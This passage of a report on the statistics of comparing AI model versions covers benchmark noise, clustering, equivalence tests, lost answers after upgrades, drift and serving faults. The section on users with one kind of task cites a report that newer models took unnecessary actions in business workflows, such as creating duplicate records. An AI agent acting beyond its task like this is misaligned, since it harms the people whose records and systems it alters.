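| Open-RS2 | 31.3% | 22.7% |
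| Open-RS3 | 29.7% | 24.7% |
| II-Thought | 32.0% | 24.0% |
| FastCuRL | 36.3% | 27.0% |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0% | 30.3% |

The developers of the Open-RS models reported gains of 10–15% on several benchmarks, but the new tests showed no significant improvement. Open-RS1 gained 0.2 points on the 2024 contest, with a margin of about 5 points from the random seeds. A true gain of 10 points on those 30 questions is therefore very unlikely, but a gain of 3 points is possible.

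II-Thought and FastCuRL improved on the 2024 questions, but Hochlehnert and colleagues concluded that the gains did not carry over significantly to the 2025 questions and suspected that the models were overfitted to existing benchmarks. This may be too harsh on FastCuRL, whose 4.7-point gain in 2025 is more than twice the standard error from the random seeds. DeepScaleR has the best evidence of a real gain. It improved by about 8 points in both years and scored higher on all four other benchmarks, though by only half a point on one.

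Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on contests this short. Repeated runs make the average on these 30 questions much more precise, but don't show how a model would do on other questions. Ten runs produce 300 answers to the same 30 problems, so one unusual geometry problem still counts for 3.3% of the score. Adding contests from other years reduces the effect of chance both in the model's answers and in the choice of questions, provided neither version could have trained on those contests.

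These were small models from early 2025 that failed most of the questions. The score of a current model that averages about 95% can't vary as much. If its answers are independent, the standard deviation of single runs on 30 questions is at most about 4 points. But two such models may differ by only one question, so a single run is still a poor way to rank them.

### Related questions count for less

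The standard formulas assume that each question gives separate information. This assumption fails when several questions share a text, a template or a topic, because a version that misunderstands the text, for example, may get all of them wrong.

Suppose the 200 questions in the earlier example are about 40 contracts, with five questions on each. In the extreme case, the 40 questions on which the tiers differ cover only eight contracts. The paid tier alone is right on every question about five of them, and the free tier alone is right on every question about the other three. The test then has eight independent results instead of 40, and the margin grows from about 6 points to 14.

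To allow for this, the tester calculates the standard error from group totals, a method called clustering. For each question, the tester subtracts the old version's score from the new one's, then subtracts the average difference for the whole test. The tester adds the results within each group, squares each group's total, adds the squares, takes the square root and divides by the number of questions. If the questions within a group are unrelated, the standard error is about the same as it would be without clustering.

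Miller compared the ordinary and clustered standard errors for Anthropic models' scores on three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Clustered error compared with ordinary error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 times |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 times |
| MGSM (school mathematics in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 times |

An error three times as large means the 9,622 DROP questions give about as much information as 1,000 unrelated ones. The effect can also be small, as it is for RACE-H, so the tester has to calculate it. These figures are for single scores. The adjustment may be smaller in a paired comparison, because some of the difficulty that questions in a group share affects both versions equally.

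### What 92 questions can show about research judgement

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) shows the limits of a small test. The benchmark uses 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research to test whether models can predict which proposal in each pair experienced researchers would prefer. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' choice on 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers.

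A model that guessed would score 50% on average, and usually between 40% and 60%. The 19 models scored between about 41% and 60%, and only Fable 5 scored above the range that chance would explain for a single model. But the best of 19 models guessing independently would also be expected to score about 60%.

Fable 5 may still have some real ability. Baig and colleagues found that its score rose from 48% at low reasoning effort to 60% at the maximum. It rose by the same 12 points, from 46% to 58%, when the model rated each proposal separately. But both tests used the same 92 pairs, so the second result does not independently confirm the first.

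The pairs also overlap, because they come from only 50 proposals and one proposal can appear in up to ten pairs. A model that badly misjudges such a proposal could lose up to 11 points. The margin of about 10 points that Baig and colleagues give for each model may therefore be too narrow, and they warn that it is difficult to draw conclusions about how the models compare.

In November 2026, Wang ran the test again with newer models. Two scored near chance and a third, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*). With 92 pairs, a score has to be below about 40% to be evidence that a model judges worse than a coin toss. The lower scores also don't show that newer models are worse judges than Fable 5. The margin of error for the difference between two models on 92 pairs is about 14 points without pairing, and a paired comparison would require both models' answers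 to each pair.

The difference between models and people is better supported. Fable 5 is 17 points below the human estimate, with a margin of error of about 13 points if all the pairs are unrelated. Most of the other models are further behind. TASTE therefore gives reasonable evidence that these models don't match experienced researchers at this task, but very little evidence about which model is best.

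### No detected difference and shown equivalence

A result that isn't significant doesn't show that two versions are equally good. In the test of the free and paid tiers, the interval from −1 to +11 points includes both zero and a 10-point gain, which many subscribers would pay for.

In an invented example from Miller, a model called Galleon leads another, Dreadnought, by a statistically significant 2.5 points on a large mathematics benchmark. Dreadnought leads by 3.1 points on a small programming test and 2.7 on a multilingual one, but neither lead is significant. Miller suggests that a careful analyst would still tend to prefer Galleon. This goes a little too far for anyone who mainly wants help with programming, because the confidence interval on that test runs from a 7.2-point lead for Dreadnought to a 1.0-point lead for Galleon.

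To show that two versions are practically equal, the tester first has to decide how large a difference would matter. If the limit is 3 points, the results have to rule out both a gain and a loss of 3 points or more. The usual method is two one-sided tests, each with a 5% threshold, which is equivalent to checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −3 and +3. In the example of the two tiers, the 90% interval runs from about 0 to +10, so the results show neither a difference nor equivalence.

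Showing that two versions are equivalent takes many questions. If they are equally good and their results differ on a fifth of the questions, the tester needs about 1,900 questions for an 80% chance of confirming that they are within 3 points of each other. Someone thinking of switching to a cheaper plan may only need to know that its version isn't more than 3 points worse. A one-sided test is enough for that, and it needs about 1,375 questions.

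Testers have to set the limit before they see the results, since someone who has already seen a difference of 2.8 points can easily decide that 3 points don't matter. In the study of AI essay graders, Sunkavalli decided in advance that a grader's agreement with human scores would count as unchanged only if a test showed that kappa had moved by less than 0.02.

### Many benchmarks and many chances to be lucky

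Announcements of new models usually include many benchmarks. If two equally good versions are compared on 20 independent benchmarks, the chance that at least one difference will be significant at the 5% level is 64%. Reporting only that benchmark would be misleading, even though its score was correct.

One remedy is a stricter threshold. Under Holm's method, the tester orders the p-values from smallest to largest. With five benchmarks, the smallest must be below 0.05/5, the next below 0.05/4, and so on, and the tester stops at the first failure. If the p-values are 0.004, 0.012, 0.03, 0.2 and 0.6, the first two pass because they are below their limits of 0.01 and 0.0125. The third would have been significant on its own, but it fails because its limit is 0.017.

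The same problem affects rankings. *evalci* (2026), which presents a Python library for these calculations, reanalysed a public comparison of many models. After correcting for the number of comparisons, it found that a third of the gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not statistically significant. Models several places apart may still differ clearly.

Strict thresholds can also hide a broad but small improvement. Suppose a new version leads on nine of ten benchmarks, but no single lead is significant. If the benchmarks are independent, two equal versions would produce a split at least that uneven only about 2% of the time. For a fair comparison, the tester should decide beforehand whether to count leads or average all the scores, and should include every benchmark that was run.

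Another method is to measure how large a difference chance alone could produce across the whole search. Sunkavalli checked all 66 pairs of AI graders for cases where adjusting for severity reversed their ranking. The largest reversal was 0.029. After random reshuffling to remove any real connection in the data, the largest reversal among the 66 pairs could still reach 0.107, so Sunkavalli reported no evidence of a reversal.

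Even with one benchmark, a tester who makes choices after seeing the scores can keep the ones that favour the expected winner. Removing refusals, changing the grading program or leaving out a disputed question may each be reasonable, but choosing among them this way can bias the result. Checking the results repeatedly also makes a false alarm more likely. If two equal versions are compared after each fifth of the questions and the tester stops as soon as the p-value falls below 0.05, the chance of wrongly finding a difference rises from 5% to about 14%.

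Corrections made after publication are hard to judge for the same reason. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) compares archived copies of the GPT-6 Astra announcement. Within about three hours, Astra's reported hallucination rate fell from 4.2% to 2%, and the rate for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 12.2% to 9.4%. Four other measures also changed. OpenAI said it made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimates of how the available models perform.

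The correction may well have been justified, and it lowered the older model's error rate too. It reduced Astra's advantage from 8.0 to 7.4 percentage points, but in relative terms the advantage grew from 66% fewer hallucinations to 79% fewer. A company that chose between these measures afterwards could say that the same correction made the improvement smaller or larger.

The tester can avoid most of these problems by writing a short plan before collecting any answers. The plan should name the versions and settings, the questions, the number of tries, the grading rules, the treatment of refusals, the main comparison and the smallest difference that matters. Posting the plan on a public registry or emailing it to someone else creates a dated record. The tester can still explore the results in other ways, but should label those findings as exploratory and check them on new questions.

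A comparison planned in advance can still be a poor one. Sunkavalli planned to compare AI graders with trained human raters on how strongly a general impression of an essay influenced its separate marks. The planned comparison used different sets of essays for the two groups and suggested that the AI graders were affected at least as much as people. A later check compared both groups on the same essays and found no credible evidence that the AI graders were affected more. Sunkavalli reported both results and identified the planned one, so readers can judge the change.

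## Gains and losses on individual questions

An average score can rise by 2 points in different ways. Suppose an old version gets 70% of 1,000 questions right and a new one 72%. The new version's chance of success may have risen slightly on every question. It may now solve 20 questions that the old version always failed, and perform the same on the rest. Or it may solve 120 questions that the old version always failed, but fail 100 that the old version always got right. Someone who relied on those 100 answers would be worse off, even though the average went up.

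### Lost and gained answers

A negative flip is a question that the old version gets right and the new version gets wrong. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) gives an example from GSM8K. Judy teaches five dance classes every weekday and eight on Saturday, and each class has 15 students who pay $15 each. The small open model Qwen 2.5 correctly answered that she earns $7,425 a week. Its successor, Qwen 3, counted one class per weekday instead of five and answered $2,925.

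The table shows the same update on 3,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam benchmark. The numbers in the second row are approximate because they depend on a rounded gain.

| | Qwen 3 right | Qwen 3 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 right | 880 | 365 |
| Qwen 2.5 wrong | 428 | 1,327 |

McNemar's test uses the same four cells. Qwen 3 gained about 428 questions and lost 365, so its score rose by only 2.1 points. Churn, the share of questions that changed in either direction, was about 26%.

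The negative flip rate has two definitions. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) divides the number of negative flips by the total number of questions, which gives 12% here. Sheng and Lu divide by the number of questions the old version got right, which gives 29%.

Losses can be counted as a share of all judgements or as a share of the older model's correct ones, and even researchers can mix up the two. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* reports that, under one grading prompt, GPT-5 mini got wrong 28% of the judgements that GPT-4o mini got right. But accuracy fell by about 21 points, from about 58% to 37%, and losing 28% of the correct judgements could lower it by only 16. The 28% must therefore be a share of all judgements, which means the newer model lost almost half of the correct ones.

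Updates with similar average gains can also differ greatly in how many right answers they lose. On GSM8K, Qwen 3 scored 3.1 points higher than Qwen 2.5 and missed only 31 of the 1,196 questions that Qwen 2.5 had answered correctly. On MMLU-Pro, the models had to choose an option without writing out any working, so more of their right answers were probably lucky guesses, which a newer model easily loses.

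Some negative flips are due to chance, because an unchanged model can be right on one try and wrong on the next. Sheng and Lu set the temperature to zero to avoid this, but that setting can exaggerate a tiny change in the model. Asking each question several times gives a better measure of how much a version has changed on it.

### Ten answers to each question

Cacioli's April 2026 study compared Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 using ten answers per question, and also covered the update from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3. It used 500 MMLU-Pro questions each in physics, law, psychology and economics.

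| | Llama 3 to 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in average score | 1.6 points | 2.8 points |
| Questions reliably better | 11.0% | 15.3% |
| Questions reliably worse | 10.3% | 12.7% |
| Churn | 21.3% | 28.0% |
| Subject with more losses than gains | Physics | Law |

Llama improved on 66 physics questions for every 100 on which it got worse. Qwen improved on 80 law questions for every 100 on which it got worse, which is weaker evidence of a loss. If a quarter of Qwen's changed questions were about law, it would have improved on about 62 and got worse on about 78, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five. In both updates, the overall differences between subjects were too large to be due to chance.

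Cacioli's Llama counts are inconsistent. A churn of 21.3% means 426 questions changed, but the reported 321 improvements and 270 losses add up to 591, or 30%.

Comparing single answers at temperature zero missed 42% of the changed Llama questions and also flagged some that had not reliably changed. The single answers differed in correctness on 329 questions, but 83 of those, or 25%, showed no reliable change over ten answers. Cacioli describes this as 25% of the unchanged questions, but it is 25% of the flagged questions. The comparison flagged only about 5% of the unchanged questions.

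### How the Reliable Change Index works

Cacioli identified which questions had changed using the Reliable Change Index, which clinical psychologists use to help tell whether a patient's improvement is larger than the measurement error. Here each question takes the place of a patient.

1. For each version, calculate the share of the ten answers to each question that are right.
2. Split the ten answers into two random halves and measure how closely the halves' scores agree across all questions. Repeat this 1,000 times and adjust for the smaller number of answers in each half. The resulting reliability is 0.973 for Llama 3 and 0.966 for Llama 3.1, where 1 means no noise.
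3. Multiply the standard deviation of each version's question scores by √(1 − reliability). This gives noise values of 0.058 and 0.062.
4. Combine the two values: √(0.058² + 0.062²) = 0.085.
5. Divide the change on each question by 0.085. A result above 1.96 counts as a reliable improvement, and one below −1.96 as a reliable loss.

A change therefore has to exceed about 0.17, which means at least two answers out of ten must change. If a question goes from five right answers to seven, the index is 0.2/0.085, or 2.4, and the question counts as improved.

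This threshold is much too low for questions of medium difficulty. If a version has a 50% chance of answering correctly, its score over ten answers has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5/10), or 0.16. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of 0.22, so chance can easily produce differences of up to about 0.44. An unchanged model would pass Cacioli's threshold on about half of such questions, and on about a quarter of questions it has a 90% chance of answering correctly.

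The noise value is so low because it is an average over all 2,000 questions. Llama 3 got 1,430 of them either right every time or wrong every time, and these add almost no noise to the average. The index then applies that average to the questions where the answers vary.

Cacioli acknowledges using a single noise value, but reports finding even more change with separate values for different difficulty levels. That result may be misleading because scores vary less within a group of similarly difficult questions, so the third step can give a smaller noise value even though the answers are just as random. The software documentation *RCI* presents a later form of the index in which measurement error depends on the score.

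Many of the changes are probably still real, because they were large. At least half of the 426 changed Llama questions moved by five or more answers out of ten, and at least half of the 560 changed Qwen questions moved by nine or ten. Counting only these large changes would give a churn of about 11% for Llama and 14% for Qwen.

Cacioli also shuffled the version labels 1,000 times to see how many improvements or losses chance would produce. For Llama, the 321 improvements and 270 losses both exceeded the chance limit of 229. For Qwen, the 306 improvements just exceeded the limit of 299, but the 254 losses did not, so Cacioli concluded that shuffling the labels could produce that many losses.

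But the limits of 229 and 299 are almost exactly what a tester would get by tossing a coin for the direction of each of 426 and 560 changes. The check therefore seems to test whether one direction is clearly more common, rather than whether the changes are larger than noise. Qwen's losses could hardly pass it, because they were fewer than its gains. Llama's losses passed only because Cacioli took them from the larger total of 591. The check is little evidence of how many questions really changed in either update.

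Regression to the mean explains part of the pattern. Among the questions that Llama 3 got right at most 20% of the time, scores rose on 163 and fell on none. Among those it got right at least 80% of the time, scores fell on 105 and rose on none. A score of ten out of ten can't rise, and it will tend to fall if it was partly luck.

Cacioli's selection of questions strengthens this effect, because the analysis by difficulty left out questions that both versions always got right or always got wrong. A question that Llama 3 answered correctly all ten times therefore stayed in only if Llama 3.1 got it wrong at least once. Regression should affect all subjects in much the same way, so it doesn't explain why Llama got worse at physics and Qwen at law.

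### Changes between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol

Cacioli, like Sheng and Lu, tested small open models with reasoning modes switched off. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, tested larger commercial models. They gave GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol the same 900 questions at medium reasoning effort and collected 50 answers to each question from each model.

The researchers counted a question as changed only if its success rate moved by at least 20 points and a statistical test on that question's answers was significant after correction for the number of questions. Testing each question on its own answers avoids using a single noise estimate for all of them. The researchers also shuffled the individual answers between versions 1,000 times, and in at least 95% of the shuffles, no question counted as changed.

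| Upgrade | Benchmark | Change in average score | Reliably better | Reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | SuperGPQA (graduate-level knowledge) | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Omni-MATH hard (olympiad mathematics) | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | IFBench (following instructions) | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | SuperGPQA | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Omni-MATH hard | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
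| | IFBench | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

Every upgrade brought both gains and losses on every benchmark. The rates of both would probably be lower on an easier test, because Xu and Wu chose benchmarks with many questions that the models got right only some of the time. In a trial of MMLU-Pro, only 2 of 30 questions were of that kind.

Some of the losses have little to do with reasoning. On IFBench, Sol's 3.9-point drop shrank to 0.04 points when the scoring ignored surface formatting. On mathematics problems, GPT-5.4 wrote an average of 7,653 output tokens per problem, while GPT-5.5 wrote only 3,705 under the same effort label. GPT-5.5 had the higher average score despite thinking for less time, but the shorter thinking may have caused some of the 6% it lost. Xu and Wu also tested the models one after another over two weeks, so a change in OpenAI's service could have contributed.

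Single answers were again a poor guide. Xu and Wu randomly drew one answer per model for each question and compared the results with the full set of 50. Across the two upgrades in the table and the direct upgrade from GPT-5.4 to Sol, there were 457 reliable changes. The single answers showed no change in 232 of these cases and a change in the wrong direction in 18. Of the 396 flips in the single answers, only 207 matched a reliable change in the same direction.

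### Predicting which answers a new version will lose

If testers could predict negative flips, they could send the risky questions to the old version or have a person check the new version's answers. Sheng and Lu looked for warning signs in six updates of small open models, using six benchmarks of exam questions, mathematics and programming. One sign was confidence, the probability a model assigns to its own answer. Other signs measured disagreement between the versions, such as how much higher a probability the new version assigns to its own answer than the old version assigns to that same answer.

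Each sign's score is the chance that it ranks a lost question as riskier than one the new version still got right. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. On MMLU-Pro, the new version's confidence scored between 0.82 and 0.85 in the five main updates. Measures of disagreement helped more often on harder mathematics and on programming, but no sign was best throughout. Combining several signs rarely improved on the best single one.

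The old version's low confidence only partly predicted which questions would be lost. It was a fairly good predictor on multiple-choice questions, a weaker one on mathematics, and often little better than guessing on programming.

These scores also depend on knowing which of the old version's answers were right, and users usually don't know that. Without that knowledge, the score for confidence on MMLU-Pro fell to between 0.59 and 0.63. One measure of disagreement had scored between 0.94 and 1.00 on the same benchmark, but only because a new answer that differs from a right one must be wrong. When the old answer may be wrong, a different answer can also be an improvement, and the measure's score fell to between 0.67 and 0.77.

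Sheng and Lu then sent the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old version, using disagreement to choose them. This clearly helped in only one of the three cases they present, a small programming benchmark where the old version repaired 5 of 17 lost answers and accuracy rose by 1.8 points. In the other two, the old version's mistakes cancelled or outweighed its repairs. Sheng and Lu chose the signs after seeing the results, so even the one success needs confirmation. The method also needs probabilities and other internal data that ChatGPT users can't get.

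An earlier approach tried to prevent negative flips through training. Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024), in *MUSCLE*, found that replacing Llama 1 with Llama 2 raised accuracy on a language test by only 0.17 points, while 10.27% of the questions became negative flips. They trained a compatibility adapter, a small addition to the new model that steers it toward the old model's predictions where its own are wrong. The adapter reduced negative flips by about 40% and raised accuracy by 6.6 points. It helped much less when the new model was far better than the old one.

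### Users with one kind of task

An average gain is a poor guide for someone who uses a chatbot for one purpose. If a new version gains 4 points each in law, psychology and economics and loses 4 in physics, its average over the four subjects rises by 2 points, but a physics student gets worse answers. The student may not notice at first, because people tend to stop checking the kinds of answers that have always been right.

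Toloka's *GPT-5.6 got smarter. Then it kept acting* describes a similar contrast in office work. GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra beat GPT-5.5 on most public tests of AI agents but scored lower on 711 private business workflows. The newer models often found the right information but then took unnecessary actions, such as creating duplicate records. Toloka also promotes its own model ranking in the post, so it has an interest in showing that public tests are not enough.

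Published scores for separate subjects can help, but they often depend on very few questions. In Xu and Wu's SuperGPQA sample, GPT-5.5 scored 24 points higher than GPT-5.4 on the six law questions and 27.5 points lower on the four military science questions. On the 180 science questions, the difference was 0.6 points.

Ten answers from each version can reveal only large changes on a single question. A fall from nine right answers to three would be significant on its own, but a fall from nine to four would not quite be. It is therefore better to collect perhaps 100 tasks of the kind that matters to the user, put each to both versions several times, and choose between the versions by their average over all the tasks.

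The individual losses are still worth reading because they may have something in common, such as a table in the question. If tables are what they share, the user can test both versions on new questions with tables, since retesting only the lost questions would make the new version look better than it is. If the new version also does worse on the new questions, the user can keep the old one for tasks with tables for as long as the company offers it.

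## Comparing versions tested months apart

Once a company withdraws an old version, nobody can ask it new questions. Comparing it with its successor means comparing an old score with a new one, perhaps from March and September. The difference between the scores reflects everything that changed in those six months. Part of it may be drift, a change over time in how a service answers, which companies don't always announce.

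### How old scores go out of date

| What changed | Effect on a later score |
|---|---|
| The alias | The same model name leads to a different snapshot |
| The serving software | The same weights give different answers |
| The default thinking time | The same model thinks for longer or for less time |
| The grader | The same answers get different marks |
| The prompt or the questions | The two scores come from different tests |

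An alias makes it hard to tell what a tester compared. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice through the same alias, two months apart, and that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed. The model may have drifted, or a different model may have replaced it.

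Testers can run both versions only until the older one is retired. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI confirmed that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, o4-mini and the original GPT-5 would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. GPT-5.4 Thinking arrived on 5 March and the three GPT-5.1 models left on 11 March, so subscribers had six days to compare GPT-5.4 Thinking with GPT-5.1 Thinking. OpenAI gave 30 days' notice that it would retire GPT-4.5 on 27 June, and 90 days' notice that it would retire o3 on 26 August. The February and summer retirements did not affect the API, so testers could still use those models there, though not under the same conditions as in ChatGPT.

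A version can also change several times before it is retired. OpenAI's system card for the August 2026 update lists three successive models called GPT-5.5 Instant, with separate safety scores for each. The table shows how often each model's answers followed OpenAI's rules on a difficult set of requests for gory content. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 76.5% on the same set.

| GPT-5.5 Instant | Answers within the rules | Sol's difference |
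|---|---|---|
| At launch | 60.4% | +16.1 points |
| After the May update | 79.7% | −3.2 points |
| After the June update | 82.7% | −6.2 points |

Sol looks much better or somewhat worse than "GPT-5.5 Instant" depending on which of the three versions with that name a tester measured. These scores measure safety, not reasoning, but the same problem can affect any benchmark.

The scores for older models in OpenAI's system cards are not always the ones it first published. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI says these scores come from "recent snapshots of those models" and may differ slightly from those in earlier cards. It also warns against comparing its tables with older ones, because graders, datasets and policies change. Comparing two scores in the same table is safer, though the older model's score may come from a later version than the one early users had.

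OpenAI ran into this problem with GPT-5.5. Before releasing the model, it forecast how often the model would break OpenAI's content rules. By July 2026, the company had changed its forecasting method so much that it couldn't fairly compare the forecast with the actual rate.

### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

The best-known study of drift, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), appeared when many users already believed that GPT-4 had got worse. It compared the March and June API snapshots of GPT-4, and two snapshots of the cheaper GPT-3.5, on the same questions, using the default system prompt and a temperature of 0.1.

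The first version of *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* reported that GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4% on a test of 500 numbers. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* called the result "a complete reversal in apparent accuracy".

All 500 numbers in the test were prime, so always answering yes would have earned full marks. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) objected to this in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* and tried 500 composite numbers, which have divisors other than 1 and themselves. The March snapshot almost always called these prime too, while the June snapshot almost always answered "composite". Narayanan and Kapoor argued that both snapshots were guessing, and that only the usual guess had changed.

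Chen and colleagues then revised the test to include 500 primes and 500 composites.

| GPT-4 | Primes right | Composites right | All 1,000 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 97.6% | 70.4% | 84.0% |
| June | 2.4% | 99.8% | 51.1% |

The March snapshot seems to have had some skill, since it recognised 70% of the composites, but checking only the last digit would have produced a similar result. Chen and colleagues drew from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor had removed every number with a divisor below 30. About two thirds of the composites in that range are even or end in 5, so a rule that calls these composite and everything else prime would score about 84% on the revised test, the same as GPT-4 in March. The score is therefore no evidence that the model could find larger divisors. In one answer it said that dividing 4,323 by 3 leaves a remainder, although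 3 × 1,441 is 4,323.

The balanced test reduced the apparent drop from 95 points to 33, and even that smaller drop may reflect the loss of a simple last-digit rule.

### Step-by-step prompts and formatting

Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 to think step by step when answering the prime questions. In March its answers averaged 638 characters and usually went through the steps. In June they averaged four characters, about the length of "[No]". Chen and colleagues also ran the questions without the request for steps, and tested GPT-4 both ways on a second task, counting the happy numbers in a short range. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits ends at 1. For example, 13 is happy because 1² + 3² = 10 and 1² + 0² = 1.

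| GPT-4 | Direct answer | Step by step | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primes, March | 59.6% | 84.0% | 24.4 points |
| Primes, June | 51.0% | 51.1% | 0.1 points |
| Happy numbers, March | 27.0% | 83.6% | 56.6 points |
| Happy numbers, June | 32.0% | 35.2% | 3.2 points |

Narayanan and Kapoor confirmed that the June snapshot did not follow the request on the prime questions. They thought this mattered little, because the March snapshot only appeared to do the work. It listed the possible divisors and then wrote that none divided the number, without testing any.

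That objection is much weaker for the happy numbers. The count can't be guessed from a last digit, and writing out the steps tripled the March snapshot's accuracy, so the steps must have helped it work out the count. The June snapshot's 35.2% is close to what a model would score by always answering "one". The happy numbers are therefore the better evidence of a change that mattered to users.

The code results depended on formatting. Chen and colleagues gave the models 50 easy programming problems, told them to return only code, and had a website run each answer unedited. The share of GPT-4's answers that worked fell from 52% in March to 10% in June, largely because the June snapshot added marks that chat windows use to display code neatly. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the first version of the study had not checked whether the code itself was correct. When Chen and colleagues removed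 the extra text, the March snapshot scored 52% and the June snapshot 70%. With only 50 problems, chance could account for much of that gain.

A change in answer format can also raise a score. On questions that required searching Wikipedia through a software package called LangChain, GPT-4's score rose from 1.2% to 37.8%. In March it had sometimes found the right answer but written it in a form that LangChain couldn't read.

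### What survives the criticism

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capabilities, which it acquires mainly in a long and expensive first stage of training, from its behaviour, which companies adjust cheaply and often. They conclude that the study showed changed behaviour and no loss of capability. This is right for the primes and the code, but the study doesn't show whether the June snapshot could still do the happy numbers task. To find out, a tester would have to get the snapshot to write out its steps, perhaps by wording the prompt differently. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the distinction hardly mattered to a user who kept the old prompt.

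The change in behaviour itself is well supported. GPT-3.5 answered 27% of the questions in an opinion survey differently in June than in March. When Chen and colleagues ran each snapshot twice, 2.8% of the answers differed between runs for March and 7.0% for June, so chance explains a small part of the change.

There is also some evidence of a small real decline in accuracy. GPT-4's score on 340 medical exam questions fell from 86.6% to about 82%, a net loss of about 15 questions. Its answer changed on only about 41 questions, so the split was at least as uneven as 28 changes from right to wrong and 13 from wrong to right. Two equally good snapshots would produce a split that uneven about 3% of the time. But the study covered eight tasks, so one such result by chance isn't surprising.

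The study compared two dated snapshots that OpenAI offered as different models, so it shows how much a model can change in an upgrade. It isn't evidence that OpenAI secretly altered a model under a fixed name. The study also used the API, while many of the complaints came from ChatGPT users.

### A GPT-4o snapshot with opposite results

Liu (2026) reported in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* that a dated snapshot, which is supposed to stay the same, had changed within about four weeks.

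In Liu's experiment, a program learned which of 11 prompting styles to use. A DeepSeek model answered each task in the chosen style and in a standard one, and the snapshot gpt-4o-2024-08-06 judged which answer was better. The program became more likely to choose styles that won. Liu then measured how far practice on text tasks changed the mix of styles the program later settled on for visual tasks. A score of zero means no effect, and Liu counts anything above 0.5 as strong.

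| Date in 2026 | Access to GPT-4o | Runs | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | api2d, an intermediary | 8 | 1.18 |
| June | api2d | 8 | 0 in every run |
| 27 June | DMXAPI, another intermediary | 10 | 1.25 and 1.01 under two learning rules |

Liu called a silent update by OpenAI the only plausible explanation for the June result. The p-value was below 0.0001, which makes chance an unlikely cause of the difference but doesn't distinguish between the other possible causes.

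In the rerun of 27 June, the effect returned in all ten runs through another intermediary, which is strong evidence that OpenAI had not updated the snapshot. After an update, the effect should have stayed at zero for everyone who used it. OpenAI could have changed the model and changed it back, but a fault at api2d is a simpler explanation. An intermediary can send requests to a cheaper model, or return errors that a program mistakes for answers. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (October 2026) presents a test for auditing such intermediaries.

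The zeros are suspicious because the program chose its styles partly at random, so the runs should have differed slightly even if the judge had no preferences. We would expect exact zeros in all eight if the program had never updated its mix of styles, for example because it couldn't read the judge's replies. Liu discarded another GPT-4o result as a data artefact after two of its measures were exactly zero.

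Liu calls the rerun an official API replication in one place but writes elsewhere that no such replication took place. Anyone with the raw replies from June could check whether GPT-4o had answered at all. Until those replies are available, the case is poor evidence of a silent update, though a good example of how a measurement can fail between two dates. It also concerns a judge's preferences, so it would reveal little about reasoning even if the snapshot had changed.

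### Faults in the serving software

A service can get worse even if the company doesn't change the model's weights. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes how this happened to Claude in August and September 2025.

From 5 August, Anthropic's software mistakenly sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs, which gave worse answers. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread requests over its servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Meanwhile, a faulty setting on some servers occasionally made very unlikely tokens probable, so a Thai word could appear in an English answer. A third fault sometimes prevented the model from choosing the most probable token.

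Suppose a misdirected request has a 60% chance of a right answer instead of 80%. If 0.8% of requests are misdirected, the average score falls by 0.16 points, which almost no test could detect. If 16% are misdirected, it falls by 3.2 points. But follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so one user's accuracy could have been 20 points lower throughout a long conversation while a colleague noticed nothing.

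The share of Sonnet 4 requests sent to the wrong servers also depended on the cloud service. It was at most 0.18% on Amazon's and less than 0.0004% on Google's. Two testers who used the same snapshot in the same week could have had different results because one of them reached it through Amazon.

Anthropic's own evaluations didn't detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. The company has since developed more sensitive tests and promised to run them continuously on the systems customers use. It also denies ever lowering quality because of demand or server load. Outsiders can't verify that denial directly, but they can measure whether the answers change.

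### Testing whether a service still runs the same model

For an open model, a tester can compare a service's answers with those from a copy of the published weights. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) describes a test that sends the same prompts to both, collects many answers from each, and calculates how far apart the two sets are. If two sets from the same model would rarely differ that much by chance, the service is probably running something else. The test cost less than $1 per service and flagged 11 of 31 services that offered Llama models. Some services' answers were further from those of the published weights than a different model's would have been.

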